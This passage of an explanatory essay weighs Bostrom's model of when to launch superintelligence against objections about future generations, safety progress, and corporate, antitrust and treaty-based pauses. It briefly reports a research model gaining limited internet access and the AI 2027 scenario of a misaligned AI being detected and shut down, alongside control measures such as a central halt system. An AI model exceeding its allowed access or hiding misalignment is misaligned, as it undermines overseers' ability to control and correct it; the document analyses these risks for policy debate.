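Critics object most strongly to the omission of future generations. A failed operation kills one patient, but a failed launch of superintelligence would also prevent anyone from being born afterward. One reader pointed out that the same reasoning could have led earlier generations to risk extinction for a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it deserves some weight, like one party in a parliament of moral views, and that it is useful to work out what each view implies. His earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, and one from 2003 showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He also argued that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. His critics answered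 that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

The waiting rule can show how much this matters. If the only goal is for humanity to survive, m0 becomes the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI, and m1 becomes zero. The table uses an assumed risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, with s at 0.1 throughout.

| Whose interests count | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 50% |
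|---|---|---|
| A person with 6 years left | 62% | none |
| The average person, with 40 years left | 19% | 9 years |
| A person with 60 years left | 14% | 13 years |
| Humanity as a whole | 1% | 39 years |

Waiting forever isn't the best choice even for humanity as a whole, because other dangers build up in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs AI risk against these dangers and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. Binder also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept much larger risks. Better safety techniques might lead these actors to launch sooner, so the techniques might not always make extinction less likely.

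Even a moderate concern for future people changes the answer considerably. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People who accepted 1,008 years instead could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would then be about 6 percent instead of 19.

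In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström also objects that Bostrom ignores what living people want. Most people would probably refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe, and many care about what happens after they die. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out because some people want a later date for their grandchildren's sake and others want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Häggström replies that this still covers only people alive today.

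Häggström thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom's answer to a similar objection was that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't address the problem that billions of people would face the risks without having been asked.

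### Life extension without superintelligence

Bostrom acknowledges that his case for hurrying is weaker if people could live much longer without superintelligence. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might be best to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them would still be alive. He also recalculates the best pauses for a world in which the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI becomes available. These pauses are longer, but usually not by much, because most of the safety progress still comes early and people still discount the future.

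However, Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. A reader complained that he models safety progress in great detail but gives this possibility only a few paragraphs. Others asked why he hadn't considered cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch but has been slow. He thinks current methods of preserving people may already work, but hardly anyone uses them. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which would be another reason to pause late.

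Even if medicine only doubled the average person's remaining life to 80 years, the wait starting from a 50 percent risk would increase from nine years to almost 16 when s is 0.1.

Bostrom's death rate also looks too high for short waits. A rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. The rates differ because most people alive today are fairly young, and their risk of death will rise as they age. With the current death rate, the launch level when s is 0.1 would be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent, and the wait would be about 21 years. Since the death rate among people now alive will rise during that time, the right answer within Bostrom's framework is between nine and 21 years.

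### The rate of safety progress

The rate of safety progress, s, affects the answer more than anything else in the model, but nobody has measured it. Researchers have no agreed measure of alignment, so they can't say whether s is 0.01, which would mean launching immediately at a 50 percent risk, or 0.1, which would mean waiting nine years. Bostrom tells readers not to focus on the exact numbers because he intends the models to illustrate general patterns.

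This uncertainty is a reason to wait a little. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and nobody knows which of those two rates is right. Compared with launching immediately, waiting two years would lower people's life expectancy by about 3 percent if s turns out to be 0.01, but raise it by about 13 percent if s turns out to be 0.1. By then, they would also know more about the true rate.

The model also assumes that safety improves with time, however people use that time. But a pause would reduce the risk faster if companies moved their best researchers to alignment than if those researchers stopped working. If a pause shifted development to a less careful company or country, the risk could even rise.

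The model also simplifies by allowing only two outcomes, a much longer life or immediate death. Several readers were more worried about a superintelligence that obeys a small group and lets that group dominate everyone else permanently. Making AI more reliably obedient would not remove this danger. If outcomes worse than death are at all likely, the case for an early launch is weaker than a comparison of lifespans suggests.

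### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reach the opposite conclusion to Bostrom's. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure to support it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. In the meantime, they would like genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could help manage the transition. Bostrom replies that everyone alive today will also die if nobody builds superintelligence, most of them within a few decades.

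Yudkowsky and Soares could accept Bostrom's method and still want a ban. If the risk were 99 percent and research did nothing to reduce it, launching would give people an average of 14 more years of life instead of 40, so never launching would be best even in the most selfish version of the model. If the risk fell by 0.1 percent a year, waiting 58 years would be best. They therefore disagree with Bostrom partly about facts, namely how high the risk is and whether current research reduces it.

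People who put the risk much lower can reach a similar conclusion for moral reasons. Someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also end all future generations, should wait until the risk falls to about the level in the last row of the earlier table. The main dispute at moderate risks is therefore over how much future people count, but this dispute hardly matters at extreme risks, because living people would also be better off waiting.

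### Can one company pause?

All of this assumes that somebody can choose the date, though Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls it. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Of the ways to pause, he finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to stop until its lead is gone. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. One company probably couldn't manage the 16-month pause in his scenario alone.

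OpenAI showed in 2026 that a leading AI company can briefly pause training. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Both pauses were meant to fix specific problems, and together they lasted less than a month, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year because of a risk it could not demonstrate.

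Paul Christiano told Patel that companies should pause algorithmic progress now, until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The American companies could then no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going badly wrong.

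Christiano's argument exposes a weakness in Bostrom's plan. A late pause may well be the most valuable kind, but it works only if nobody steals the system while researchers study it. Christiano thinks the security repairs might take 6 to 12 months, and an early pause of that length would make a later one possible. But the companies would spend those months with weaker models, which are less useful for safety research. They would also need some assurance that their rivals weren't using the time to overtake them.

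### Can companies pause together?

If every leading company slowed down at once, none would fall behind the others. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models could look like a violation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

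In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such statements. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

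Guidance might be enough for companies to share test results or agree on security standards. An agreement to stop training for six months would be much riskier without clear legal protection. The law also allows a company to decide independently to slow down, or a government to impose the same limit on all companies.

### Can governments pause?

A government could make a pause last longer, but Bostrom lists many ways it might backfire. If the pause came too early and nothing seemed to happen, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes with less outside scrutiny. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, capability could jump suddenly and more dangerously when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because there would always be some reason to put off the launch for another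 year.

One reader replied that many of these problems come from pausing badly, rather than from pausing itself. For example, a ban that also covered research on algorithms would prevent much of the sudden jump. That is true of an ideal pause, but Bostrom is concerned with the pauses that governments would actually adopt, and a campaign for an ideal pause may lead to a badly designed one.

The AI Futures Project described a late pause in the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*. After evidence emerges that the leading American company's best AI is misaligned, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes to slow down. The company brings in outside researchers, shuts the system down and builds safer ones whose written reasoning people can follow. The government gives the company computing power from its American rivals, which helps it keep its lead over China. The forecasters didn't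 present this ending as a recommendation, and they considered its assumptions about alignment optimistic.

In the story, the committee can act only because somebody notices the problem and tells the committee about it. Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed policies that address this step. In a 2024 TIME article, he and the policy analyst Dean Ball called for leading companies to disclose new capabilities, publish their safety arguments and the goals they train their models to follow, and protect whistleblowers. These measures would not slow AI down, but they would give governments a better chance of recognising when they needed to slow it.

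The most detailed plan for a pause that lasts years is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that researchers at MIRI published in November 2025. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing AI for safe purposes. Because the members wouldn't trust one another, they would track AI chips and verify how the owners used them.

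Chips are practical to control because few companies can make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Algorithms are much harder to control. If they became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that had previously required 27 times as much computing power. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That would require governments to monitor researchers as well as machines, which is the kind of control Bostrom fears could make the world more totalitarian.

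The draft acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. A more limited deal might be easier to reach. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Negotiators would have to prepare the inspections in advance, because the pause would be most useful in the first few months after AGI became possible.
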